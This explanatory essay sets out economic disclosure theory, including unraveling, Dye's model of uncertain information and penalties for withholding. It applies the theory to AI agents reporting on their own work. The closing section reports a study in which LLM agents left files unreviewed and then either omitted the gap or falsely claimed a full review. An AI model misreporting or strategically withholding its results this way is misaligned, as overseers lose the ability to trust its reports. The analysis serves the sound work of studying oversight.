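# Conditions under which truthful senders can profitably withhold information

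## Why silence should reveal bad news, and what the argument assumes

A disclosure game is an economic model in which a sender holds evidence about something a receiver cares about. The sender chooses what to show, and the receiver sees it and then decides how to act, such as whether to buy, lend, convict or approve. The sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Economists have applied the model to sellers who know the defects of their goods, firms that learn their earnings before investors do, and prosecutors who choose which exhibits to bring to court. The model also fits, though imperfectly, an AI system that reports on its own work to the people or software overseeing it.

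The best-known result about these games is that withholding information should not help the sender. A receiver that knows the sender has evidence, but does not see it, suspects the worst, so a sender that foresees this suspicion discloses the evidence. Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling. Yet firms and sellers withhold a good deal, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, calls the result "non-descriptive" and then turns to models in which the result fails. Each of these models describes a condition under which a sender that never lies can still gain by withholding.

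### The argument on a simple case

Suppose an AI agent finishes a piece of work whose quality, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows x and can prove it without effort or expense. The overseer sets its estimate to the expected value of x given what it has seen, and the agent wants that estimate to be as high as possible. If the agent discloses x, the estimate is x. If the agent says nothing, the estimate is some number P.

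If the agent stays silent whatever its x, the overseer learns nothing from silence, and its estimate P is 0.5. But any agent with x above 0.5 would then do better to disclose it. Once those agents disclose, the overseer can infer from silence that x is below 0.5, so P falls to 0.25. Agents between 0.25 and 0.5 now prefer to disclose, which lowers P to 0.125. Each round halves P, and the only value at which it stops falling is zero.

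These rounds are a way to rule out candidate equilibria, and nobody has to play them out. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no one gains by changing strategy and the beliefs match what senders do. In any equilibrium, the agent discloses above some threshold t and stays silent below it. An agent exactly at t must be indifferent between the two, so P must equal t. But P must also equal the average quality of silent agents, which is t/2 when qualities are spread evenly between 0 and t. Both conditions hold only when t is zero.

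The even spread simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Smith's proof covers any continuous distribution on an interval. If P is the average value of the silent senders, and senders stay silent only when their value is below P, then their average must also be below P, which is a contradiction. The starting point doesn't matter either. In his example, students have grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only those above 3.8 show their transcripts. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 wants to disclose. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and it keeps falling as more students disclose.

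The arrangement is stable when P is zero, because no agent gains by hiding x. An agent whose x is exactly zero may disclose it or stay silent, and the overseer reaches the same estimate either way.

### Where the result comes from

Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, started from markets where buyers cannot see quality. A price that reflects average quality is too low for sellers of better-than-average products, who may leave the market. Certification gives them an alternative, and the process, in his phrase, "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied disclosure by bidders for a company's shares. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised their result to a monopolist selling a product of unknown quality.

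Grossman gave his seller no rivals and no future dealings with the buyer, the conditions most favorable to silence, and still found full disclosure. With free entry, the result would be unsurprising, because good sellers would set themselves apart from bad ones. Grossman illustrates full disclosure with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the box is empty. On these assumptions, a law against lying is enough, and also requiring disclosure would reveal nothing more.

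The label on the apple box is true but vague, and vagueness gives a truthful sender far more options than showing or hiding information. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) covers all these options. In its model, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. A report is any set of possibilities that contains the truth. The agent in the running example could report "x is at least 0.3", "x is between 0.3 and 0.9", or "x is between 0 and 1", which amounts to silence. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) still uses this kind of message, with a definition taken from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986).

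In Milgrom's proof, the agent can always prove its exact x, so in equilibrium the overseer's estimate is never below x. An overseer that reasons correctly is also right on average, so its estimates across all possible values of x must average 0.5, as x itself does. Since no estimate is below the true value and the two averages are equal, no estimate can be above the true value either, and the agent gains nothing by being vague.

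The same reasoning helps explain cases where unraveling fails. As long as the receiver's estimates are right on average, it can overestimate some senders only if it underestimates others, and an underestimated sender must have some reason for not proving its case. So for any supposed exception, one can ask which silent senders the receiver underestimates and why they stay silent. If there are none, either the receiver is making a mistake or the sender wants something other than a high estimate.

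### When withholding counts as profitable

Withholding is profitable when a sender with a bad fact does better by staying silent than it would if the receiver knew the fact. A sender can have good reason to stay silent even when withholding is not profitable in this sense.

Suppose that proving x lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, that only agents above 0.6 therefore do it, and that the overseer rates silent agents at P = 0.3. An agent with x = 0.4 is right to stay silent, since silence gives it 0.3 and proving x would leave it with only 0.1. It would still do better if the overseer knew its quality without proof. An agent with x = 0.1 profits from the overseer's ignorance, because it is rated at 0.3. It gains the extra 0.2 because better agents also stay silent to avoid the loss from proving x, which raises the rating for all silent agents.

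A sender can withhold information without making a false statement. Grossman illustrates this with a diamond that weighs one ounce. A seller who says it weighs at least half an ounce is truthful, as is a seller who says nothing, but a seller who claims two ounces is lying. Similarly, if an AI agent runs forty tests and two fail, "all forty tests passed" is a lie, while "thirty-eight tests passed" is true but incomplete. An overseer can catch the lie by checking the sentence against the test log. To catch the omission, it has to notice that something is missing from the report, which requires some idea of what could have been there. Jiang (2019) makes the general point in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that verification eliminates lies from disclosure but can seldom exclude omission.

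If a salesman truthfully says "I have reported everything I know," his report is also complete. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify this statement, and so tell when the salesman is concealing something. This is a strong assumption because, although a log can prove that a test failed, it is hard to think of a document that could prove nothing else was withheld.

A sender may also be truthful by disposition, rather than because someone would check its claims. The classical models rely on checks, such as product demonstrations, warranties, auditors and advertising laws. If the receiver knew that a sender was truthful by disposition, the sender could credibly state things that nobody can check. Asking such a sender "Have you left anything out?" would achieve much of what unraveling does, because a sender that had withheld something could not answer no. It could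 only decline to answer, and the receiver would draw a conclusion from the refusal.

### What the argument takes for granted

Milgrom and Roberts asked whether a decision-maker needs several competing parties to learn the truth. They found that a single interested party may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and that party's preferences. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or not well informed, even competition between parties is not generally enough. Their conditions, and the others the running example depends on, can be separated as follows.

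| The argument assumes that | Without the assumption |
|---|---|
| the receiver knows that the sender has evidence | a sender with a bad fact can pass for one with nothing to show, as in Dye's model of 1985 |
| the receiver knows how much evidence the sender has | the sender can show the favourable part, and the receiver cannot tell how much is missing |
| disclosure is free | senders with middling facts stay silent to save the cost, and worse ones shelter among them |
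| everyone can rank the possible facts from worst to best | the receiver may have no single worst fact to assume, so no reading of silence deters every kind of concealment |
| the receiver knows which way the sender is biased | the receiver cannot tell whether the missing fact is too high or too low for the sender's purposes |
| there is one audience | a fact that would please one audience may hurt the sender with another, so silence need not mean bad news for the first |
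| there is one date for disclosure | a sender can wait, and the receiver cannot tell hiding from not having heard yet |
| the receiver draws the inference | a receiver that treats silence as neutral leaves the estimate near the average, and every sender below the average gains |

Dropping an assumption does not always help the sender. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender that gathers information in secret and has limited room to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as it can be and still learns everything the sender discovered.

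The assumption that disclosure is free also ignores the time and effort the receiver needs to understand what is disclosed. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could in principle explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, but only if the patient had four years for medical school. Milgrom modelled a related limit, in which a buyer can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the least favourable one reported.

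In a small example of this, an agent's quality is the average of two test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and an overseer has time to read only one. The agent shows the higher score. If that is 0.8, the overseer infers that the other is below 0.8, expects it to be 0.4 on average, and estimates the agent's quality at 0.6. An agent that scored 0.8 and 0.1 has a true average of 0.45, so the overseer overrates it by 0.15. An agent that scored 0.8 and 0.7 is underrated by the same amount and cannot correct this, because the overseer will not read its second score. An agent can therefore benefit from hiding a bad result even when the overseer knows how many scores there are and reasons correctly.

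### Full disclosure as one outcome or as the only one

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) separates the reasoning behind two claims about unraveling: that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists, and that every equilibrium discloses fully. The first claim holds if the receiver can respond to any concealment by assuming the worst, so that the sender gains nothing by concealing. The second requires the stronger condition that, in any group of types that send the same message, at least one strictly prefers to break away and prove what it is.

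In the running example, someone always prefers to break away because a slightly higher x earns a slightly higher estimate. A yes-or-no decision removes that incentive, as Titova and Zhang point out. Suppose the overseer approves the work if its estimate is at least 0.6, and the agent cares only about approval. Let every agent with x of 0.2 or more report "x is at least 0.2". Their average x is exactly 0.6, so the overseer approves them all, including those below 0.6, which it would reject if it knew their quality. Agents above 0.6 could prove that they are better, but they already have approval and would gain nothing by doing so.

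The same game has another equilibrium in which the overseer treats "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2 and rejects it. Agents above 0.6 then have to disclose more to pass, and the rest fail. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how each side expects the other to behave.

Ali and colleagues study senders that never gain from full disclosure. Their leading case is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to her. If she does, the monopolist charges her exactly that amount and she keeps nothing. Suppose her value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and production costs nothing. A monopolist that knows only this charges 0.5, so a buyer with a value of 0.8 keeps 0.3 and has no reason to reveal her value. In such settings, full disclosure, partial disclosure and complete silence can all be equilibria. More exactly, any pair of payoffs that the sender could achieve by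 committing in advance to a rule for releasing information can also be achieved, at least approximately, in some equilibrium without commitment.

Some equilibria in which the sender stays silent exist only because the definition of equilibrium is too weak. Milgrom describes one in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but it is hard to believe that a buyer would ignore a precise and proven fact. Milgrom excludes this case by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, expected or not. This requirement is sometimes too weak. Jiang considers a hedge fund whose investors do not know how far back its trading record goes. The manager can still show nothing in equilibrium, because investors may respond to any partial record by assuming that a long run of losses came before it.

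Someone who wants to rely on unraveling can leave disclosure to the sender's incentives if every equilibrium involves full disclosure. If full disclosure is only one possible equilibrium, the receiver also has to make clear that it will hold missing information against the sender.

### The argument applied to AI reports

An AI agent that writes software or runs analyses produces logs of its actions, test results, and error messages from the tools it called. These records come closest to verifiable evidence, if the agent cannot alter them and the overseer can read the logs or rerun the tests. The agent's own description of its work does not qualify, and neither does its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer), because a model can write false statements in either.

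Silence in this setting means that the agent's report omits some of the trail, though usually not all of it. For example, the agent may list five results and leave out a sixth, or describe the working version of a program but not the three attempts that crashed. An overseer that reads the full logs has no silence to interpret. The theory becomes relevant when the logs are too long or too many to read and the overseer relies on the summary, like Milgrom's buyer with room for only a few facts.

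The sender's payoff is the part of the model that fits trained AI systems least well. People or automated graders score a system's outputs during training, which makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the graders reward work that looks good to them, "the agent wants a high estimate" is a reasonable shorthand for the resulting habits. But a trained system need not be maximising anything when it writes a report. It may leave out a failed test because the reports it learned from were short, or because it was told to summarise.

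This matters because unraveling depends on the good types at least as much as on the bad ones. It starts when an agent with x = 0.7 discloses its result to avoid being taken for average. If agents omit their results out of habit, regardless of what the results are, unraveling never starts. The correct estimate after silence is then still 0.5, and an overseer that used skeptical inference anyway would mark down good and bad work alike.

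The receiver may also be two different readers: the grader in training, whose reactions shape the agent's habits, and the overseer, who later depends on its reports. A grader that gives average marks to reports without test results rewards every agent with below-average work for leaving them out. A grader that marks such reports down could push the agent towards disclosure step by step, much as in the rounds of the argument, without the agent reasoning about what anyone will infer. An overseer who becomes skeptical only after deployment may keep its own estimate of the work accurate, but it will not change what the agent discloses unless the agent adjusts to its reader.

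The model also assumes there is no doubt about what the sender knows. An error message in a log shows that a tool failed, but not that the agent was aware of the failure when it wrote its report. An overseer that is unsure whether the agent knew cannot treat the omission as a decision to hide the failure.

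## Not knowing whether the sender has any evidence

An AI agent that reports no test result may not have run a test, or it may have run one and left out a bad result. An overseer that cannot tell which happened has no reason to assume the worst about every silent agent. An agent with a bad result gains from withholding it if the overseer mistakes it for one that ran no test.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, modelled investors' doubt about whether a company's managers have any information to disclose. He wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to release facts, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Fear of helping competitors cannot explain this reluctance, because a fact that helped competitors would change the firm's earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is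 Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model and derived an equation for how much managers withhold.

In the model, the sender has no evidence with probability q. It is informed with probability 1 − q, meaning it knows x and can prove it at no cost. Whether it is informed does not depend on x. The receiver knows q but not whether the sender is informed. An informed sender chooses between disclosing x and staying silent. An uninformed sender can only stay silent, because it cannot prove that it knows nothing.

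The probability q can also cover other senders. Smith includes managers who do not care about the share price and managers who know something but cannot convey it credibly. An AI agent that omits both good and bad results by habit also fits, because its silence does not depend on x. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, describe all these cases as ones where disclosing is free for some senders and infinitely costly for others, and only the sender knows which applies.

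### Why full disclosure breaks down

If every informed agent in the running example disclosed its result, only uninformed agents would be silent. Their work is of average quality, so the estimate after silence, P, would be 0.5. An informed agent with x = 0.2 would then gain 0.3 by saying nothing. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium, however small q is.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018), in *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, prove the same for senders with a wide range of aims, including some who occasionally agree with the receiver about the best estimate. In the classical case nobody stays silent, so a receiver that assumes the worst about silence is never contradicted. Once some senders have no evidence, silence occurs regularly, and the receiver's estimate has to fit the senders who stay silent.

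Unraveling still begins, but it stops early. Let q be 0.25, and suppose at first that all informed agents below 0.5 hide their results. Silent agents then average 0.35, so informed agents between 0.35 and 0.5 do better to disclose. Once they do, the average among silent agents drops to about 0.334, and further rounds bring it down to one third, where it stays. Without the uninformed agents, it would fall to zero.

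### The threshold condition

As in the classical argument, informed senders disclose above a threshold t that equals P. Only the make-up of the silent group has changed. It now contains all the uninformed senders, whose average is E[x], the expected quality before any report, and the informed senders below t. Write F(t) for the probability that quality is at most t, and m for the average quality of senders below t. The estimate after silence is then

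P = (q·E[x] + (1 − q)·F(t)·m) / (q + (1 − q)·F(t)).

Setting P equal to t, multiplying out and collecting the uninformed senders on the left gives

q(E[x] − t) = (1 − q)·F(t)·(t − m).

The product F(t)·(t − m) is the average amount by which informed senders fall short of t, counting those above t as zero. It equals the area under F from the lowest quality up to t, because a sender at x adds to F over the whole stretch from x to t, and so adds exactly t − x to the area. Jung and Kwon's equation is therefore

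q(E[x] − t) = (1 − q) ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx.

The left side is what uninformed senders lose. The receiver rates each of them at t, but would rate them at E[x] if it knew they had no evidence. The right side is what withholders gain, since each gets t in place of its own lower x. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, read the equation as a balance between a downgrade for managers who have received no information and an upgrade connected with those who have. They also note that the integral is the value of a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price even if it is worth less. Silence gives an informed sender a similar option, because it can exchange any x below t for a rating of t.

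As t rises from the lowest possible quality, the left side falls steadily and the right side grows from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one t, and there is a single equilibrium. This t is below E[x], because at E[x] the uninformed would lose nothing while the withholders would still gain. The receiver therefore always treats silence as somewhat bad news. When quality is distributed symmetrically around its average, informed senders disclose more than half the time.

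The equilibrium P is also the lowest estimate that an overseer who reasons correctly could draw from silence, under any pattern of disclosure. Smith points this out, as do Gietzmann and Ostaszewski. Adding a sender to the silent group lowers the group's average only if the sender is worse than that average. So the average is lowest when every informed sender below it is silent and every informed sender above it has disclosed, which is the equilibrium pattern.

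Smith shows that if quality in this model follows a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure does not depend on the mean or variance of quality. A higher mean raises the disclosure threshold by the same amount. A higher variance puts more senders below any given threshold, but it also makes the withheld information worse on average, which lowers the threshold by just enough to cancel the effect. Smith therefore doubts that the theory can explain why more profitable firms would disclose more if investors already know which firms are more profitable.

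### How much concealment a little doubt allows

In the running example, F(x) = x and E[x] = 0.5, so the condition becomes q(0.5 − t) = (1 − q)t²/2. Its solution is

t = P = √q / (1 + √q).

Since quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, t is also the share of informed agents that withhold. Including the uninformed agents, a share √q of all agents stay silent, and 1 − √q of those silent agents are withholding evidence.

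| Chance that the agent is uninformed (q) | Informed agents that withhold | All agents that are silent | Silences that hide something | Loss to each uninformed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% | 90% | 0.41 |
| 0.04 | 17% | 20% | 80% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.49 | 41% | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.81 | 47% | 90% | 10% | 0.03 |

When a quarter of agents are uninformed (q = 0.25), a third of informed agents hide their results, so a silent agent is as likely to be hiding something as to know nothing. When only 1% are uninformed (q = 0.01), about 9% of informed agents still hide their results. They account for 90% of silent agents, so an overseer who assumed that a given silent agent was hiding something would usually be right.

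The amount of hiding shrinks much more slowly than q. When t is small, few informed agents withhold and each gains little, so their total gain is about t²/2. The uninformed agents are also few, but each loses almost 0.5, so their total loss is about q/2. The gain and the loss balance when t is roughly the square root of q. To halve the share of informed agents that hide, the overseer therefore has to cut the chance of ignorance to about a quarter of what it was.

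This suspicion harms agents that did nothing wrong. When q = 0.01, the overseer rates every silent agent at 0.09, even though the uninformed agents' work averages 0.5. The worst withholder, with x = 0, gains only 0.09 by staying silent.

This assumes that the overseer is right about q. Suppose it believes that a quarter of agents are uninformed when only 1% are. It rates silent agents' work at one third, and agents whose work falls below that withhold their results, but the work of silent agents averages only about 0.18. Withholders then gain far more than the uninformed lose, so agents in general profit from seeming to know their results less often than they do. The formula does not correct the overseer's mistake. But it does let us infer what the overseer believes from how it rates silence, since a rating of P makes sense only if q = (P/(1 − P))². Gietzmann and Ostaszewski similarly point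 out that an outsider could work out from share prices how often the market thinks managers are uninformed.

### A gain for one agent and a gain on average

When the agent's payoff is the estimate itself, withholding raises some agents' payoffs and lowers others' by the same total amount. At q = 0.25, withholders together gain 0.042 per agent in the population, and uninformed agents lose the same amount. The average estimate is 0.5, as it would be if every informed agent disclosed. An agent that does not yet know whether it will have a result, or how good the result will be, therefore cannot expect to benefit from being able to withhold it.

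That changes if the overseer has to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose it approves work when its estimate is at least 0.3, the agent cares only about approval, and q is again 0.25. Under full disclosure, the overseer would approve the informed agents with x of at least 0.3 (52.5% of all agents) and the uninformed agents (25%), for a total of 77.5%. When agents may withhold, the overseer's estimate for a silent agent is at least one third whatever the informed agents do, so it approves silent agents. Informed agents with x below 0.3 therefore stay silent, and the overseer approves every agent.

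Here the agents gain on average as well as individually. The approval rate rises by 22.5 percentage points, entirely because informed agents get work approved that the overseer would have rejected if it had known what they knew. Uninformed agents lose nothing, since a rating of one third passes just as a rating of 0.5 does. The overseer is worse off because the additional work it approves averages only 0.15.

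Given what it can see, the overseer does better to let the bad work through than to reject all silent agents. If each approved piece of work is worth its quality minus 0.3, approving every report yields 0.20 per agent. A firm rule of rejecting silence would yield about 0.18, because it would also reject the uninformed agents' work. Full disclosure would yield about 0.23.

A slightly stricter standard can reverse the result. Suppose the overseer requires 0.4 and agents whose work meets that standard prove it. Silence is then worth about 0.34, so silent agents are rejected. The approval rate is 45%, compared with 70% under full disclosure, and the agents who lose approval are all uninformed ones, whose work is good enough on average. Withholders gain nothing. At the original standard of 0.3, silence is sure to pass once q exceeds about 0.18. Withholding can therefore benefit senders as a group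 when the decision is yes or no, but only if silence meets the standard.

### When the receiver may learn the fact elsewhere

An overseer may have sources other than the sender, such as logs, a second agent or a user's complaint. Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, show that the effect of such sources on disclosure depends on exactly what the receiver finds out.

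If q = 0.25 and the overseer discovers half the time that a silent agent had a result, though not what it was, the threshold falls from 0.333 to 0.264, so fewer agents hide their results. An agent that the overseer catches gets the average rating of all withholders, which is 0.13 here. Among agents that would otherwise hide, the better ones would lose the most from that rating, so they disclose. Ebert and Schneider note that Dye reached this conclusion in 1998.

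If discovery reveals x itself, the threshold rises to 0.387 and more agents withhold. An agent that the overseer catches gets the same rating it would have had by disclosing, so it loses nothing by staying silent. If the overseer finds nothing, a silent agent is now more likely to have no evidence, so its rating goes up. The overseer still ends up knowing more, because it learns the quality of half the withholders, and the share of informed agents whose quality stays hidden drops from 33% to 19%.

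Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, reach a different conclusion for a stock market, where managers disclose more when investors' own information is more precise. These investors hold noisy information about the firm whether or not its manager knows anything. More precise information helps them tell whether the manager is informed, so the price after silence follows the hidden bad news more closely, and managers gain less by withholding it. The result probably differs from Ebert and Schneider's because the outside information arrives differently. In this market it affects the price after every silence, whereas in Ebert and Schneider's model someone either uncovers the whole fact or learns nothing about it.

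Jung and Kwon considered outside news that arrives after the sender has kept quiet. Suppose, with q = 0.25, that an agent with x = 0.2 has said nothing and has a rating of one third. The overseer then learns from someone else that the work's quality is at most 0.3. Silence would now earn a rating of only 0.1, because the range of possible quality has shrunk to between 0 and 0.3 and the threshold has shrunk in proportion. The agent therefore proves that its quality is 0.2. This reveals that it was withholding the result before, unless it obtained the result only after the outside news came. A disclosure that follows bad news from elsewhere and shows that matters are less bad than people feared is one of the few visible signs of earlier concealment.

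Outside news can also be false. In Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, an outside report always arrives after the sender chooses whether to disclose. In the basic version, the report can be accurate only if the sender is informed, as with a leak from inside a firm. If informed senders disclosed every quality above one third, a report that put a silent sender at 0.6 would have to be fake, because an informed sender of that quality would have proved it. A fake report suggests that the sender is uninformed, so the overseer's estimate would jump up as the reported figure crossed one third.

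The jump rules out a single threshold. An agent just above one third would do better by staying silent than an agent just below it would, because accurate news about it would make it look uninformed. In equilibrium, informed agents hide results below a lower cutoff and disclose those above a higher one. Between the cutoffs they sometimes disclose, and more often as quality rises. The lower cutoff is always above the threshold that would apply without the news, so the news reduces disclosure. The receiver may still be better informed overall, because it also sees the news.

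### Penalties for proven withholding

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that punishing senders for hiding evidence can make concealment more common. In his model, the owner of an asset must disclose any estimate they have of its value before selling it. If the seller says nothing, an investigator reviews the case after the sale, detects withholding with probability d, and never accuses an uninformed seller. A seller caught withholding pays the buyer β times the overpayment, which is the price after silence minus the price the asset would have fetched with disclosure.

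Let x again stand for what the seller knows about the value. The seller receives x by disclosing and P − dβ(P − x) on average by staying silent, so silence gains the seller (1 − dβ)(P − x). As long as dβ is below 1, this gain is positive whenever P exceeds x, just as it would be without a penalty. At a given P, damages therefore reduce the gain from withholding but deter nobody.

Damages do raise P. Buyers bid more for an asset sold in silence because they know they may receive compensation, and the higher price leads more sellers to withhold information. In the threshold condition, the right side is multiplied by 1 − dβ, so t must rise to restore equality. With q = 0.25 and dβ = 0.5, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.333 to 0.387. Higher damages and better detection both raise it further.

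This result depends on how Dye sets the damages and on who receives them. If the same proportional penalty went to the state instead of the buyer, the price after silence would not rise and the threshold would stay at one third. A fixed fine does deter withholding. If the expected fine were 0.1 however bad the hidden fact was, and the overseer collected none of it, the threshold would fall to about 0.24. Such a fine first deters senders just below the threshold, because they gain least from withholding, and the worst facts stay hidden.

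The proportional penalty also works if it is large enough. When dβ exceeds 1, a seller with x below P expects to lose more in damages than it gains from silence. Dye's formula then implies that sellers disclose bad facts and hide good ones, but only because it allows negative damages, which pay a seller for having hidden a good fact. If damages cannot be negative, every informed seller discloses. While dβ stays below 1, increasing the penalty achieves nothing or does harm.

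In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model a firm whose value changes over time and which risks a lawsuit if it fails to disclose bad news. As another side effect, this risk crowds out the disclosure of good news. They still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when competitors could use it.

### Proving ignorance

The effect depends on uninformed senders being unable to prove that they have no evidence. If they could all prove it, they would, since doing so would raise their rating to 0.5. Only informed senders would then have any reason to stay silent, and unraveling would be complete.

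Proof of having no result is less useful than it sounds if only some uninformed agents can give it. Suppose q is 0.25 and four out of five uninformed agents can show that they have no result, perhaps because a log they cannot alter records that no test ran. They do so, and the overseer rates them at 0.5. Among the remaining agents, the chance of being uninformed is 0.05/0.80, or about 6%. The threshold for this group is 0.2, so a fifth of informed agents still hide their results, down from a third. The uninformed agents who cannot prove it are worse off, because the overseer now rates them at 0.2 instead of one third.

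A sender's statement that it has no evidence doesn't prove that it has none. A rule against lying relies on the chance that someone will later discover the lie, and a false claim of ignorance is hard to expose without access to what the sender knew. Hummel and colleagues require every message to survive later checks against the facts, so an uninformed manager in their model can send only the empty message. If the receiver knows that the sender is truthful by disposition, however, "I have no result" needs no proof. For AI systems, the usefulness of such an answer depends on how well overseers can tell what a system knew.

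### How often company managers withhold

Nobody outside a firm can see whether a silent manager has something to hide, so researchers use the model to estimate how much silence is deliberate. Marinovic (2020) explains the basic method in the lecture slides *Estimating Disclosure Models*. If values are normally distributed, the frequency of silence depends only on q, so a researcher can infer q from the observed frequency and then calculate the deliberate share. In the running example, agents are silent with probability √q, so silence in half of all cases implies that q is 0.25 and that half the silences hide something.

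In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) estimated a richer model from managers' annual earnings forecasts. In the model, a manager who has information one year is more likely to have it the next, which helps explain why firms that forecast tend to keep forecasting. They found that something other than strategy, such as a lack of information, prevents disclosure 35% of the time. Informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time, and 24% of silent managers are informed. Strategic withholding increases investors' uncertainty about earnings by 3%. Managers' concern for the share price reduces withholding by a third, because investors become more skeptical of silence.

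These figures imply that managers are silent in about 46% of cases. From that frequency, the basic method would instead estimate that 24% of managers are uninformed and that nearly half of all silences are deliberate. Part of the difference probably comes from managers' track records. A manager who issued a forecast last year is likely to have the information this year too, so investors tend to suspect that a sudden silence is deliberate, which makes withholding less profitable. Estimates of concealment therefore depend heavily on the model used.

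Other estimates by overlapping teams vary just as much. In an earlier version of the work, which used quarterly guidance, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic estimated that something prevents disclosure in 30% to 46% of cases. In the remaining cases, firms withheld information strategically 4.3% to 20.7% of the time. Between a third and two thirds of firms did not fit the model of strategic reporting. Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) allowed for managers who build reputations over time. They concluded that 80% of firms manage information strategically, that firms conceal information about 40% of the time, and that this concealment raises market uncertainty by just under 8%.

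In the basic model, an informed manager never discloses a fact below the threshold, yet managers often announce bad news. In their work on random disclosure costs, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu find many negative surprises among earnings forecasts and attribute them to differences in firms' costs and benefits from disclosure. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits. Hummel and colleagues argue that a manager will disclose very good and very bad news, but withhold news in between, if the manager's preferred share price rises and falls more steeply with the firm's true value than investors' own valuation does. They cite evidence that firms are more likely to disclose extremely bad news than moderately bad news.

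Earnings may be a poor place to look for uninformed senders. Smith questions whether a firm could lack useful information about its own earnings. He considers drug trials a better fit, because outsiders do not know when results arrive, and a company that says nothing may have nothing to report yet.

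## What overseers can tell about what an AI system knew

Investors waiting for the results of a drug trial cannot check whether the company already has them. The overseer of an AI agent often has more to go on, because the software that runs the agent usually records every command and its result. In principle, the overseer can use these records to check whether the agent had a test result before it wrote its report. How well Dye's model fits AI oversight therefore depends on how much doubt about the agent's knowledge remains despite the records.

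A test result can be missing from an agent's report for three reasons. The agent may never have had the result, because it didn't run the test or the test crashed. It may have overlooked the result, which was in its context (the text a model can draw on while it works), by failing to connect it to the report. Or it may have withheld the result, meaning that it considered the result and then left it out.

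In the model, the share q consists of agents that never had the result. It can also include agents that overlooked the result, provided that they overlook good and bad results equally often. If they overlook bad results more often, silence indicates a worse result on average, even though no agent is hiding anything. Suppose every agent in the running example has a result and reports it unless it overlooks it, and that agents overlook 40% of results below 0.5 and 10% of results above 0.5. The silent agents' results then average 0.35. The overseer only needs to know how the probability of silence varies with x to estimate the quality of these agents' work. It also needs to know why they are silent if it wants to change what they report, because suspicion can influence an agent that anticipates it but not one that failed to notice the result.

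### Agents that leave files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents folders of files to review and recorded which files they opened. The five tasks were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, and do three kinds of code review. All the files fitted into each model's context, so no model had to skip any for lack of room. The measure was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line from it that appeared nowhere else in the folder.

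Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A separate model compared the reports from these 774 runs with the lists of unopened files. It classified 52.8% of the reports as falsely claiming a full review, 27.5% as not mentioning the gap and 19.6% as admitting it. The prompts had asked agents to explain how they scoped the review, so agents that didn't mention the gap left out information the user wanted.

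The mix of omissions and false statements differs widely between models, as a selection of the twelve shows.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap omitted | Full review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
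| All twelve models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 comes closest to a truthful sender that withholds. Opus 5 always either admitted a gap or made a false claim about it. Smyth and colleagues also count both omissions and false claims as "misleading" reports. By that measure, Grok-4.6 does worse than Opus 5 (76% against 59%), although it made false claims far less often.

An agent that did all the reading itself had a record of its tool calls in its context, so it had information about which files it had opened. For this fact, q is close to zero, so an overseer has good reason to be suspicious when a report mentions no gap. On these tasks, at least 63% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from incomplete reviews.

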